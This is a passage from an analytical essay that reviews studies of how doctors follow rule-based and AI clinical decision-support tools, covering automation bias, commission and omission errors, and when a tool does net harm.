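Susanto and colleagues ran their trial online in November and December 2023. The 102 doctors had a median of six years' experience, and 63 of them were training in cardiology. The nine cases described adults aged 40 to 75 with no history of disease from clogged arteries. The doctors placed each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke in one of four bands: below 5%, 5% to 7.5%, 7.5% to 20%, and 20% or more. They then decided whether to prescribe aspirin, a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) or blood-pressure drugs, and whether to refer the patient for heart tests one to three hours away.

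Three cases gave only the standard risk factors, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The other six also covered factors such as obesity and a family history of early heart attack, which three of those six patients had. Each doctor saw one case of each kind with no tool, one with "Risk Calculator 1" and one with "Risk Calculator 2".

Risk Calculator 1 was the American College of Cardiology's public calculator with its logo hidden and the patient's data already entered. Its formula uses only the standard risk factors. Risk Calculator 2 was a mock-up of a machine-learning tool that also uses the additional factors. A GP wrote its output for each case, two cardiologists scored it independently, and a third reviewed it. Both calculators gave a risk band and treatment advice.

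The table shows the share of correct answers in the 306 decisions made under each condition, and the average time per case.

| | No tool | Risk Calculator 1 (formula) | Risk Calculator 2 (simulated AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk band | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |
| Statin | 35.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Aspirin | 67.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 80.1% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Referral for tests | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.2% |
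| Time per case | 72.8 seconds | 62.6 seconds | 63.6 seconds |

Risk Calculator 2 clearly improved classification, but the formula did not. Both calculators clearly improved statin prescribing, and the small gap between them could be due to chance. The simulated AI had the lowest scores for aspirin and referral, though those differences could also be due to chance. Its advice did not cover referral, so doctors had to decide that themselves.

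### Right statin, wrong risk band

The formula's poor result on classification is partly due to how the researchers marked the answers. They based the correct risk bands on clinical guidelines, then reclassified the patients who had additional risk factors. The formula leaves those factors out, so a doctor who accepted its band for such a patient could be marked wrong.

Doctors did not always need the right risk band to choose the right statin, because both calculators gave treatment advice and neighbouring bands can lead to the same strength of statin. With Risk Calculator 1, the formula, doctors chose the right statin in 185 cases but the right band in only 140, so in at least 45 cases they prescribed correctly for a patient they had misclassified. Risk Calculator 2, the simulated AI, led to 77 more correct bands than the formula but only 12 more correct statin decisions. The formula achieved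 about 87% of the simulated AI's improvement in statin prescribing.

Doctors also had more room to improve on statins than on blood-pressure drugs. Without a tool, they were right about a third of the time on statins and 80% of the time on blood-pressure drugs. Earlier Indonesian research had found gaps in doctors' awareness of statin prescribing, which either calculator could help fill by stating the treatment.

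The gap in classification, 45.8% against 70.9%, might suggest that doctors trusted the simulated AI more. But the trial measured whether doctors were right, which is different from how far they moved towards the advice. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a doctor either adopts a calculator's band or does as well as doctors with no tool, who were right 44.1% of the time. If Risk Calculator 2 was always right, doctors must have adopted its band in about 48% of cases to reach 70.9%:

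0.48 × 100% + 0.52 × 44.1% = 70.9%

Doctors who adopted the formula's band as often as the simulated AI's would have scored 45.8% if the formula matched the answer key in just under half of the cases. The two calculators would then have had the same influence and differed only in how often they matched the key. If the formula instead matched the key for every patient without additional risk factors, or two-thirds of the cases, doctors would have adopted its band only about 8% of the time, and the simulated AI would have had far more influence.

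The statin results make the second possibility less likely. By the same reasoning, doctors took the formula's statin advice in at least 39% of cases and the simulated AI's in about 45%. Doctors who accepted a tool's treatment advice that often would probably not have ignored its risk band almost entirely. The results for each level of case complexity would help settle the question, but Susanto and colleagues left them to a separate report.

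### What a simulated AI tool can test

The GP and three cardiologists who produced Risk Calculator 2's output also decided what the correct answers were. A real trained model would sometimes be wrong, especially when data were missing or patients differed from those it was trained on. Susanto and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype may not reflect the true difference in performance between an AI tool and the existing calculator.

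The trial therefore shows what happens when doctors get advice from a tool that agrees with a panel of specialists, but not that machine learning is needed to produce such advice. Risk Calculator 2's main advantage was that it took account of factors such as family history and obesity, which a fixed rule can also include. A hospital wanting better classification could try adding those factors to its formula before buying a learned model.

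Doctors put 29% of patients in the wrong risk category even when the advice they received matched the answer key. Comments from two of them suggest why. One felt that Risk Calculator 2 was more accurate than Risk Calculator 1 but explained too little, so its advice still needed checking against guidelines. Another found it less convincing because it gave a risk category without listing the patient's risk factors. In the survey afterwards, 79% of the doctors said they would follow Risk Calculator 2's recommendations, and 70% said they would follow Risk Calculator 1's. The shares who would use each calculator if they had access to it were 82% and 83%.

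The researchers recruited the doctors through the Indonesian Heart Association, and most were aged 26 to 35, so they were not typical of Indonesian GPs. Older GPs in remote health centres, who have less training in cardiology, might rely more on either calculator.

### The same advice under different labels

The Indonesian trial hid the label, so it could not show whether the label matters. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already tested this in *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the experiment attributed it either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist.

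The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians showed no clear preference. The label did not significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis. Both groups did much better when the advice was accurate, radiologists by about 40% and the other physicians by about 38%. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis on the page anchors readers, who then look for features that fit it. This could happen whoever they think wrote the advice.

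Psychiatrists reacted to the label much as the radiologists had. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* describes an experiment in which they rated summaries of clinical notes and treatment recommendations for depression. They rated identical material lower when they believed AI had produced it, except when a treatment recommendation was wrong. These ratings do not show whether the psychiatrists would have treated a patient differently.

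*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, summarises a more recent randomised study, which also found that the believed source of advice had little effect on doctors' decisions. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from.

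Other studies disagree about the direction of any effect. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. In two of them, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from another person. By contrast, the clinicians in the trial on predicting imminent death gave more weight to an algorithm than to a colleague. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI system's suggestion changed the doses significantly, whereas seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. But the two kinds of advice differed in more than their source, since a single suggested dose is easier to follow than a set of colleagues' choices.

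Several experiments on how advice is labelled have recruited members of the public. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, survey participants read health advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought somebody should follow it. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 people recruited online judged whether an X-ray showed a fracture, with advice labelled as coming from AI or from radiologists. Clinicians can weigh the advice against their own training, so these results may not apply to them.

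Overall, the label "AI" seems to affect what clinicians say about advice more than what they do with it. All of these experiments compared AI with a person, which limits what they can show about rule-based tools. None gave one group of clinicians advice labelled as a standard risk score and another group the same advice labelled as a learned model.

### A points score introduced as machine learning

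An experiment in Vienna comes closer to that comparison, because the researchers presented a simple score as AI. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 physicians in anaesthesia and intensive care for *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Each had up to four hours to review the paper records of 59 real, critically ill patients and estimate each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own.

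The researchers told the physicians that the estimates came from "two independent artificial intelligence systems using the latest machine learning technology". In fact, both systems showed the same figure for each patient, based on the 4C score, a points system for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. The only difference was that one also displayed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced its estimate.

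The median weight of advice was 0.33, which corresponds to a shift of 4 percentage points towards the computer's figure. It was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians kept their original figure in 30% of their answers. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, a move halfway to the computer's figure.

The English GPs who saw QCancer's figure kept their own estimate about as often, but they gave the advice more weight on average (0.54) because many of them adopted it outright. The two experiments do not establish that the AI label reduced the score's influence, since they used different doctors, patients and questions, and one average is a median and the other a mean. They also provide no evidence that calling a score "machine learning" makes doctors follow it more.

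The physicians rated the influence of "calculated scores" at 3.8 out of 10, nearly the lowest of all the factors listed. They rated the influence of the computer model at 5.7, even though it was itself a calculated score. They were still fairly good at judging how much the computer had swayed them, since those who reported more influence had given its advice more weight.

Asked months later how far they had trusted each system, participants who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with the chart and 4 to the other. The chart had raised trust without raising influence, as the explanation of QCancer had done for the English GPs. Similarly, for the intensive-care doctors choosing drug doses, explanations added nothing measurable to the effect of the AI's suggestion, and how useful a doctor said the explanation was did not predict whether it had changed the dose.

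The Vienna result is weak evidence about good explanations, because Laxar and colleagues filled the chart with random values and included some fictional factors. Several physicians questioned them. The experiment was also designed to detect a difference in weight of 0.2, so it could have missed a smaller one. Arrows on an X-ray are a more concrete explanation, and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports in its title that they helped physicians who were not radiologists when the advice was correct. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

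### Learned alerts in working hospitals

Hospitals have compared learned and rule-based tools mostly for medication alerts, and the learned tools appear to do much better. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which used a machine-learning system called MedAware alongside an older rule-based one. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

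The last figure probably means that MedAware led to eight times as many prescription changes per alert, not in total. If it were a total, each MedAware alert would have been about 800 times as likely as a rule-based alert to change a prescription. On the per-alert reading, the rule-based system, with 100 times the alerts, still produced about 12 times as many changes. The older system therefore had more influence overall, but interrupted doctors far more often to achieve it.

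The two systems also warned about different prescriptions. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have issued 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. A higher acceptance rate may therefore reflect which problems a system warns about, and how many warnings it gives, more than how it reaches its conclusions.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports on MedGuard, a learned system that checked 438,596 prescriptions and issued alerts for 2.28% of them. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts and rejected about 43%. The researchers compared this with the higher override rates of rule-based systems in other studies, but their own study had no comparison group. The narrowly aimed painkiller warning, which was rule-based, did better than MedGuard, with an override rate of 37%. Narrower triggers may also explain much of the advantage of learned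 systems.

### How few direct comparisons there are

The reviews published in 2026 found little direct evidence on this question. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) searched 4,074 records and found 11 studies that compared AI tools with usual care or non-AI tools. All four of the randomised or similar experiments had a high risk of bias, and none of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. The benefits were most consistent for structured, protocol-based tasks such as screening and referral. Fixed rules are also easiest to write for these tasks, so a comparison with usual care alone does not show that the AI was necessary.

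Jackson and colleagues deliberately excluded rule-based tools from their review. They argue that AI is more complex and less transparent, so clinicians may be less willing to accept its advice and findings about older tools may not carry over. This is reasonable, but their review cannot test it without rule-based tools for comparison. Twelve of the review's 45 studies used simulated AI, as the Indonesian trial did, and only two took place in real clinical settings. *AI in orthodontic treatment planning*, a June 2026 review, was meant to compare systems that learn from past cases with systems that follow rules. The researchers changed the plan before reading the full articles because virtually no study had tested both in the same trial.

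Language models are even less well covered. Only three of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used them, and its search ended in May 2025. The review describes a trial in which doctors with access to a chatbot did no better at diagnostic reasoning than those without, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. A more capable tool does not automatically have more influence, but the trial did not include a rule-based tool, so it cannot show which kind doctors would have followed more.

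The Indonesian trial is the only one of these studies that gave the same clinicians both a standard formula and a supposedly more advanced tool on matched cases, and its advanced tool was simulated. This evidence is too thin to show that sophistication makes no difference to influence, but it suggests that a fixed formula can change prescribing nearly as much as better-informed advice when both state a treatment. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more when it gave them instructions than when it presented information neutrally, and a rule-based tool can give instructions just as easily.

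Accuracy is a stronger argument for a learned model than greater influence. If clinicians follow two tools equally often, the more accurate one will lead to better decisions and benefit patients. A hospital choosing between them would want to know how often each is right for its own patients, and whether adding a few terms to the simpler tool's formula would make it as accurate.

A better test of influence would compare a real learned model, including its mistakes, with a formula that presents its advice in the same format. Researchers would choose past patients for whom the two tools disagreed and whose outcomes were known, so that no panel of experts had to write both the advice and the answers. Clinicians would give a first estimate, see one tool's advice under a randomly chosen label, and then revise. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* shows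 how to separate trust in a source from the strength of its evidence. That study used 52 scenarios about abdominal pain, with the probability of each diagnosis fixed in advance, and varied whether the advisers were human or AI. Adding a formula as a third kind of adviser could show whether clinicians gave a learned model more weight than its accuracy justified.

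## What happens when the rule is wrong

A fixed rule gives an answer for whatever a clinician enters, even if the entry is mistaken or the rule's writers did not consider such a patient. The advice can therefore be wrong even when the software works as designed. The table lists four common faults.

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | QCancer's figure depends on whether a GP enters bloating as "swelling" or "pain" | Checking the entry against what the patient said |
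| Patient outside the rule's scope | An insulin formula raises the dose after a large liquid feed | Knowing how the patient is fed |
| Outdated threshold | A protocol aims for a blood glucose that a later trial links to more deaths | Results from a large trial |
| Missing condition | The HEART score can class a patient with the highest troponin rating as low risk | Looking at the separate items behind the total |

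An attentive clinician can notice most of these faults at the bedside, but not an outdated threshold. A nurse following the old glucose target would have seen patients reach it, as intended, but could not have detected the extra deaths among their own patients.

Defaults can also be wrong for a particular patient. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* identifies reliance on an unsuitable default dose as one source of error in electronic prescribing. Prescribers in the study also mentioned the risk of relying too much on the system.

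### Wrong readings of heart tracings

Most machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also print a diagnosis. Conventional software measures features such as heart rate and the height of each wave, then labels whatever falls outside set limits. Emergency Medicine Cases, an education site for emergency doctors, notes that this software cannot compare the tracing with the patient's earlier ones and takes no account of the patient. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes in about 39% of 526 automatic readings. The mistakes were linked to patients' age, body mass index and undiagnosed thickening of the heart muscle.

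In 2003 Tsai and colleagues asked 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) to interpret 23 tracings with or without the computer's diagnosis, and wrong diagnoses significantly influenced their answers. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, describes a larger experiment at a Czech hospital with 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other branches of internal medicine. Each doctor read the same 100 tracings three times, four weeks apart: once with no diagnosis, once with a single diagnosis and once with four to choose from. Half of the single diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

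The doctors accepted nearly 90% of the correct single diagnoses. The cardiology trainees also accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones and the other trainees accepted 42.3%, although the difference could be due to chance. Some of the doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided, so these percentages overstate how many errors the machine caused. But both groups were clearly less accurate when shown a wrong diagnosis than when shown none. The experiment may also understate the problem, because doctors who keep finding wrong diagnoses have reason to become suspicious and might accept more errors from a machine that is usually right.

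A wrong computer reading of an ECG can change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor interprets the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), researchers gave 105 residents at teaching conferences a short case and one ECG. Some copies carried a wrong computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others carried no reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of the residents who had the wrong reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who had none. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the wrong reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. The reading may have acted as a second opinion that made them more willing to intervene. The experiment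 used only one ECG, but it shows that a study measuring only doctors' diagnoses can miss much of a tool's influence.

These are commission errors, and they also happen in ordinary care. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, researchers checked the ECGs of 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom the software had diagnosed with either of these irregular heart rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Physicians left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites another study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases.

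### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

The ECG studies mostly concern advice to act on something that is not there. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also measured omission errors. In the study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree each worked through nine written cases in the simulated prescribing system. Each case came with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In one case, prescribing that drug could have been lethal.

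Each student had three cases with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. A correct alert flagged the dangerous drug. In the wrong-alert cases, the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

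| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 159 of 324 cases (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Withheld a safe drug | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) |

Students made commission errors, withholding a drug that the patient needed, in 64.3% of cases where the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% of cases without alerts.

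The top row shows the omission errors. Students had no help in either the no-alert cases or the cases where the software missed the danger, but the share of dangerous prescriptions was 28.7 percentage points higher in the latter. Students probably took the lack of a warning to mean that the drug was safe. The false alert about another drug in the same case may also have distracted them, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

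The students were inexperienced and no real patient was at risk, so the percentages would differ on a ward. The students overrode about a third of the false alerts, often after finding no support for the alert in the drug reference.

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), tested qualified doctors, but only for commission errors, which come from following wrong advice. The 26 English GPs each prescribed for 20 written cases, then saw a tool's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time, and the GPs' overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The advice improved the prescription in 13.1% of the 520 cases, but in 5.2% the GP switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

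The 5.2% switch rate understates how often wrong advice led GPs to abandon a right answer, because it is a share of all cases, including those with good advice and those where the GP was wrong to start with. About 156 cases had wrong advice, and GPs would have begun with the right answer in about 79 of them. They abandoned it in about 27, or roughly a third. By the same estimate, GPs who began with a wrong answer and saw right advice corrected themselves in about 38% of cases. On these rough figures, GPs followed good advice only slightly more readily than bad.

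### A wrong label and 60 outcomes

None of these experiments let doctors see what happened to the patients. In practice, a doctor who keeps seeing "low-risk" patients fall ill should begin to doubt the rule. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether physicians would learn in this way.

The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, and the only information about each was a label, attributed to an AI system, giving the patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. Thirty patients were labeled high and thirty low. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to treat, then saw on screen whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

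Throughout, patients had the same chance of recovery whichever label they had. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups. It had no effect on either group in the second, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
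|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the label in both experiments and still believed it after 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, this harmed patients because physicians withheld a useful drug from many of those labeled "low sensitivity". Based on the average treatment rates, about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with about 19 of the 30 in the other group. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and concluded that it worked.

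Acting on the label made it hard to discover that it was wrong. To judge whether the drug works in a group, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving about three for comparison. A physician who compared "high sensitivity" patients with the others without allowing for treatment would also have found that the label predicted recovery quite well. About 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, against 48% of the others, simply because a larger share of the "high sensitivity" group had received the drug.

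This explanation does not cover the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of label or treatment. But the average physician would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and about eight in the "low sensitivity" group. A physician who counted successes would have thought the drug twice as useful in the first group. The screen also showed evidence against the drug, since about 13 of the 19 untreated "low sensitivity" patients recovered anyway.

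Physicians seem to have paid little attention to the untreated patients. Their ratings of the drug were almost the same in the two experiments, although it worked in one and did nothing in the other. For "high sensitivity" patients, the ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Many physicians may have rated the drug by how often patients got better after taking it.

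Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought well of AI to follow the label more closely. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a detectable effect.

The most serious objection to the study is that following the label may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or well tested. Doctors learn to rely on established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, because a classification usually draws on far more patients than one doctor sees. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from reasonable trust in the label, but they reply that the recovery rates should at least have changed the final ratings. This reply is fair for the second experiment, where the physicians rated a useless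 drug at nearly 70, but weaker for the first, where they had seen few untreated "high sensitivity" patients.

The task was also artificial, with two choices, one label and no medical history. In practice, clinicians know more about their patients, which should help them notice a bad label. But they rarely see the outcome seconds after the decision, and they may never see it. The physicians thought the label came from AI, but a simple cut-off that sorted patients into two groups would have looked the same on the screen.

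### When a tool does net harm

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having if its good advice helps more than its bad advice hurts. Suppose that right advice raises the share of correct decisions by G percentage points compared with having no tool, and wrong advice lowers it by L points. If the tool is right in a proportion p of cases:

net effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L

If a tool is right in a proportion p of cases, gains G points when it is right and loses L points when it is wrong, its net effect is positive only when p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). With G = 15 and L = 20, the break-even point is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. A tool that is right 70% of the time adds 4.5 points on average (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20), and one that is right half of the time subtracts 2.5.

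If all of the improvements in Goddard's experiment came from right advice and all of the harmful switches from wrong advice, then the gain from right advice (G) is 13.1 ÷ 0.7, or 18.7 points, and the loss from wrong advice (L) is 5.2 ÷ 0.3, or 17.3 points. The tool had to be right more than 48% of the time to help, and it was right 70% of the time.

The effect of a wrong alert in Lyell and colleagues' work depends on the type of error. In the table, the row for dangerous drugs compares an alert that catches the danger with one that misses it. The last row compares a correct alert with a false one. In that row, withholding a needed drug counts as being as bad as prescribing a dangerous one.

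| | G (points) | L (points) | Tool must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, prescribing advice | 18.7 | 17.3 | 48% of the time |
| Lyell and colleagues, dangerous drugs | 40.8 | 28.7 | 41% of the time |
| Lyell and colleagues, alerts that appear | 40.8 | 56.9 | 58% of the time |

By these figures, the students would have done worse with software that caught only a third of dangerous prescriptions than with no software, because they would have missed more of the other two-thirds. A hospital that counts only the alerts its system issues will not detect these omission errors.

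The last row changes if one error is worse than the other. If prescribing a dangerous drug does three times as much harm as withholding a safe one, G is effectively 122.4, and alerts do net good once 32% of them are right. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can decide how accurate its alerts need to be.

G and L also change with the tool's accuracy. Clinicians who have learned that a tool is usually right check it less, so each remaining error does more harm. If L in the first example rose from 20 to 40 while G stayed at 15, the break-even point would rise from 57% to 73%. The tool would still do more good than harm if its accuracy had risen above 73%. When most alerts are irrelevant, clinicians dismiss nearly all of them, so false alerts do little harm but true ones do little good.

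A tool can also improve decisions on average while harming a group of patients. Suppose again that G = 15 and L = 20, and that the tool is right for 90% of patients in a large group but only 40% in a small group whom the rule fits badly. Decisions improve by 11.5 points for the large group and get worse by 6 points for the small one. If the small group is 5% of all patients, the overall gain is still 10.6 points, so the hospital could not detect the harm from the total alone. The ECG software's errors were linked to age and body mass index, so a hospital would have reason to calculate the net effect separately for older and heavier patients.

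### What makes errors likelier

In the prescribing experiment, extra work did not make students significantly more likely to follow wrong alerts or to miss dangers that the alerts had missed. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation in some cases and lengthened other cases from three drugs to eight. Their result does not support the traditional explanation that people fail to catch a machine's errors because of their workload. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on automated systems, complacency occurs when people have several tasks to do at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

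The result may reflect the design of the experiment more than conditions on busy wards. Students with no alerts missed the dangerous drug about as often in the long cases as in the short ones, so the long cases were probably not much harder. Interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned. A second analysis by Lyell's group is harder to dismiss. Students who made omission errors had experienced less mental load than those who did not, which suggests that they had left the checking to the software rather than being too busy to do it.

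Wrong advice misleads inexperienced clinicians more, but it misleads experienced ones too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so a fixed rule that gave the same categories might well have had a similar effect.

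Records from practice show a less clear pattern. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The least experienced physicians accepted the largest share of readings, but the most experienced accepted nearly as many. These figures do not separate necessary changes from mistaken ones. In Goddard's experiment, GPs with less clinical experience changed their answers more often after seeing advice, but were no more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

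The effort of checking may matter more than either workload or experience. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people trust a system too much when it is hard to verify that it is working correctly. To check an alert, a student in the prescribing experiment had to look up one drug in a reference that the alert linked to. To check that the software had not missed anything, the student had to look up every drug on the list, which meant eight in the long cases. Omission errors were indeed more common than commission errors (77.8% against 64.3%), although the difference was statistically significant only in the interrupted cases.

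Making a tool's advice easy to check is not enough, because some people look at the evidence that contradicts it and follow it anyway. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people viewed all the information they needed to reject wrong advice but still acted on it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study, who had all 60 outcomes in front of them, may have done something similar. By 2017, attempts to reduce automation bias through training or prompts to verify had had little success.

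### The dispute over the term "automation bias"

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias specific to machines. They were criticising *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that compared physicians who received erroneous chatbot recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. Doctors will make more mistakes when they get false information, whether it comes from a chatbot, a laboratory or a colleague, so comparing good and bad advice from the same machine cannot show that the machine made the bad advice more persuasive.

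The same objection applies to the experiments on rule-based tools. Novotny and colleagues compared wrong diagnoses with right ones and with none, and Lyell and colleagues did the same with alerts. Nobody in either experiment received the same wrong advice from a person.

Other evidence also favours the objection. Vinas and colleagues had run the same task in 2025 with anonymous internet users, without saying that the labels came from an AI system, and those participants also followed the wrong labels. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, inaccurate advice worsened doctors' diagnoses to a similar degree whether they thought it came from AI or from an experienced radiologist.

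The objection is less convincing for omission errors. When the prescribing software missed a dangerous drug, it displayed nothing false about that drug. The students did worse than in the cases without alerts, probably because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the drug was safe. But people can also give false reassurance by saying nothing. A doctor who knows that a pharmacist reviews every prescription may check less carefully, and so could also miss more of the errors that the pharmacist overlooks.

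The dispute is partly about what "automation bias" means. If it means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, the students showed it, whether or not they would have trusted a pharmacist as much. If it means deferring to machines more than to equally reliable human advisers, none of these experiments establishes it. The break-even calculation is the same under either definition, because the harm to patients depends on how often clinicians follow wrong advice, not why they follow it.

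An experiment could settle whether machines have a special influence by giving clinicians the same cases and advice, some of it wrong, and randomly attributing the advice to a rule-based tool or to a colleague. A third group would get no advice. The researchers would have to describe the tool and the colleague as equally accurate, because otherwise a difference might only reflect a reasonable belief that one was better. To test omission errors, they would tell clinicians that software, a pharmacist or nobody had screened the prescriptions, and leave a dangerous drug unflagged in every group. They would also log which drugs each clinician looked up. If clinicians checked less and missed more when they believed software had done the screening, the bias would be specific to machines. If the software and pharmacist groups did equally badly, and both did worse than the group told that nobody had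 screened, the problem would be reliance on any second check.

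## Tools that clinicians cannot override

When clinicians can refuse a tool's advice, they catch some of its errors but also reject some of its good advice. If they cannot override the tool, neither happens, so its value depends almost entirely on how often the rule suits the patient.

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly absolute block on ordering warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's blood-thinning effect, so patients who take both can bleed dangerously. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to the block or to usual practice. They counted the block as successful if the clinician did not re-enter the order within ten minutes.

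Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 such orders under usual practice (13.5%). This difference of 44 percentage points is several times the average effect of ordinary on-screen tools, although trials of those tools measured other outcomes. But the trial ended early because the block delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin.

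The drugs do interact, but the rule did not allow for how urgently these patients needed them. A doctor can sometimes give both safely by testing the patient's blood often and adjusting the warfarin dose. Four delays in 194 blocks is about one in 50. Whether that is too many depends on how many bleeds the block prevented, but the trial was designed to measure orders rather than bleeds.

### From interview to funding level

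Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) covers a whole national programme, whereas the Philadelphia block covered one pair of drugs in two hospitals. Since 1 November 2025, the IAT's results have determined older people's priority and how much government funding they receive for care at home under the Support at Home scheme. The tool controls access to services such as cleaning and food preparation, not medical treatment.

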